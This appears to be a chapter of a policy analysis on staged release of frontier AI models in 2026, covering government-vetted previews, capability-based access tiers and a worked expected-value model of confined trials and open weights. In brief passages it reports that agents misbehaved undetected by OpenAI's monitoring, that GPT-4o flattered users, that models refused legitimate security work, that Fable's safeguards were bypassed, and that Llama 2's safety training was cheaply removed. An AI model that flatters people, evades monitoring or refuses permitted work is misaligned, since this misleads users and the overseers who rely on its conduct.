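President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was supposed to make such decisions more predictable. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency's director would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with the government. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

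BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so OpenAI was negotiating without one when it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name.

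OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of restricted access should not become the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders who need them. The company accepted the restriction because it considered it the surest way to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in gaining more customers, but the objection has merit. A hospital that needed to find flaws in its software had no obvious way to get onto the list, and the public had no way to judge whether the government had chosen well.

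Public access followed on 9 July, after CAISI had tested the model and OpenAI had sent experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this and said that companies need no permission. That may be legally correct, but Anthropic had lost its best product to a government order two weeks before the preview, which gave companies more reason to comply with a government request.

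OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards would let legitimate users do their normal work, and the preview was a good way to test this because 20 organisations can discover within days that a filter keeps interrupting them. They could reveal much less about attackers, since the government had vetted them all. For evidence about misuse, OpenAI relied on specialists and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised processors. OpenAI ran the preview mainly because of government pressure, although it also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases.

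Some limits remained after the public launch. IT Brief UK reports that users of OpenAI's most cyber-focused models must log in with hardware-backed passkeys, which make a stolen password much less useful.

### Astra and Argon

Evidence played a clearer part in the delay of GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and slowed the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

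Many cyber defenders had complained that AI models refused legitimate security work. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Astra's release began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days". A few days is long enough to notice that a service is overloaded or that a filter blocks too much, but too short to learn how organisations come to rely on a model or how a patient attacker would use it. The release was more delayed than staged, because OpenAI did most of its learning before anyone outside had access.

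OpenAI staged access to Astra mainly by ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI can widen that group later without changing what everyone else has.

Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. If Trajectory Labs correctly identified the model its agents were using when they probed Epoch AI's website, Argon had reached a small research company within three weeks. Giving agents an impossible task is a good experiment for an early stage of release, provided the network is closed.

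Anthropic's code-scanning service, which runs on Mythos 5.2, widens access by task instead. Anthropic knows what requests to the service should look like, so it can check how people use it more easily than it could with an open-ended preview.

### Do stages add anything to good testing?

OpenAI usually releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses experience with each to improve the next, an approach called iterative deployment. The argument for it resembles OpenAI's case for limited internal use, which is that no test covers everything people will do with a product. For instance, when OpenAI finds a new way past GPT-5.6's safeguards, it fixes the problem and adds the method to its tests. Society also gets time to adjust to each model before the next one arrives.

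A sceptic can reply that a separate early stage adds little if the developer has tested for dangerous abilities, left a margin for error and monitored use. Most new models are only slightly better than what people can already use, so with these precautions the first thousand customers are unlikely to reveal anything alarming. The early stage also makes everyone else wait for access.

This is a good argument against holding back routine updates, but it is less persuasive for a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also depends on everything else going well, which is a demanding condition. Amazon found its bypass within days of Fable's launch despite the earlier testing, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect signs that its agents were misbehaving. A developer should therefore use longer stages when a model is a bigger jump from the previous one or when the developer's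 tests and monitoring have recently failed.

The sceptic's argument also suggests that an early stage should produce evidence that testing could not, for example about how well staff at a real company catch the system's errors. If the first users only repeat the developer's own tests, they add little evidence.

### Who should choose the first users?

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, and the US government approved OpenAI's. A developer that chooses its own partners may prefer friendly customers, and a government that approves them may favour organisations for reasons unrelated to safety.

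*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Such a board could give access to people whose uses the developer had not considered. It would also protect auditors, who might otherwise soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model. METR admitted that it weighed this risk when it wrote about OpenAI, which suggests that the fear is realistic.

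Toh and Jain (2026) go further in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposing that regulators or an independent standards body decide who may use which systems. Their model has three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously, and developers could publish the weights. Users of systems for research and business would have to provide more identification as the systems became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, with full records and no public weights.

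A regulator would rate each system for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety).

For example, a tutoring program might rate 1 on capability but 3 on autonomy because it can work for days and send messages without approval. It would belong in tier 3, regardless of how its developer labeled it. A developer could also start in a higher tier and move down after supplying missing safety evidence, which amounts to a staged release in which a regulator controls the steps.

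The rule rightly takes powers to act as seriously as intelligence, but it is hard to apply to a product like Fable 5. The underlying model would surely rate 3 on capability, and under MAIAM a good safety record can't lower that rating. If the regulator rated the model alone, the public could not use Fable at all. If it rated the product together with its classifiers, Fable might qualify for a lower tier, depending on how well the classifiers worked.

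Toh and Jain leave many of the cut-offs to regulators and admit that methods for evaluating models are still immature. They acknowledge that restricting the top tier concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway. The proposal is most useful for separating how dangerous a model is from which organisations should have it, two decisions that were mixed together in 2026.

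### What a trial is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a trial justifies the delay. A product will be useful for two periods. It yields 10 per period if the developer releases it to everyone and 2 if it stays confined. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which does no harm in confined use. If the developer releases a flawed product, the overall result, including the product's earnings, is −200.

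If the developer releases the product now, the result is 20 with a probability of 90% and −200 with a probability of 10%, so the average is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2.

Keeping it confined for both periods yields 4. The developer can also run a confined trial in the first period, release the product in the second if nothing turns up, and withdraw it if the trial finds the flaw. A sound product then yields 2 + 10 = 12. A flawed one yields 2 if the trial finds the flaw and −200 if it doesn't. Let s be the chance that the trial finds a flaw that is there. The trial is worth

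0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × [2s − 200(1 − s)] = 20.2s − 9.2.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Release now | −2 |
| Stay confined | 4 |
| Trial that finds 80% of flaws, then release | 7 |
| Trial that finds 30% of flaws, then release | −3 |

The trial is better than staying confined only if s is above about 65%. At 30%, it is even worse than releasing the product immediately, because the developer loses most of a period's benefit and still misses most flaws. A trial's value depends on what it can reveal, and its length and cost are poor guides to that.

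A developer can keep a product confined even after a trial goes well. If the product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, a clean result from a trial that catches 80% of flaws lowers that chance to about 2%, while a clean result from a trial that catches 30% lowers it only to about 7%. In this example, release makes sense when the remaining chance is below about 4%, so the developer should keep the product confined after the weaker trial.

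The same trial can have a high s for one flaw and a low s for another. GPT-5.6's preview was probably good at finding filters that blocked legitimate work, but it was poor at finding ways for criminals to misuse the model, because no criminals took part. Similarly, the maker of a shopkeeping agent would learn little from a week with friendly customers about how the agent manages staff over several months.

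Developers can seldom know s exactly, but they can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the first users report. They can also review the faults that surfaced after earlier releases and estimate how many a trial of this kind would have caught.

Permanent confinement compares much worse with release when the product stays useful for longer. If the product is useful for ten periods and the other figures stay the same, releasing it now is worth 70, keeping it confined is worth 20, and a one-period trial that finds 80% of flaws is worth about 79. The trial still has to find more than about 36% of flaws to beat immediate release, as it did with two periods, because in both cases it delays the full benefit by one period.

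### Open weights remove the way back

So far the calculation has assumed that a flaw does all its damage once the product is out. A developer that hosts the product may be able to do better. Suppose it notices the flaw quickly and switches the product off, so that the overall result is −50 instead of −200. In the two-period example, releasing now is then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13,

while the trial that finds 80% of flaws is worth about 10. Release beats the trial, and staying confined is still worth 4. This is the best case for iterative deployment: the flaw does its damage slowly, someone notices it, and the developer can take the product back. GPT-4o's flattery roughly fits this description, but a stolen database does not.

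Nobody can withdraw open weights, so the result stays at −200 and releasing now is again worth −2. In this example, being able to withdraw the product adds 15, far more than the trial does.

A confined trial is also less informative if the developer plans to publish the weights. Toh and Jain point out that people can retrain a downloaded model, merge it with others or connect it to tools, and that tests of the original don't cover the resulting systems. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. If a trial finds 80% of the flaws in the original, but half of all dangerous flaws appear only after someone modifies the model, s falls to 40%. A trial followed by release is then worth about −1, which is worse than staying confined.

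A developer that intends to publish weights can raise s by paying vetted testers to retrain the model for harmful tasks. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, though these may lack the abilities that make the largest one dangerous. Or it can host the model for a few months before publishing it, if the weights don't leak in the meantime as Stable Diffusion's did. These measures help only before publication, so the developer should require much stronger evidence for publishing than for any earlier step.
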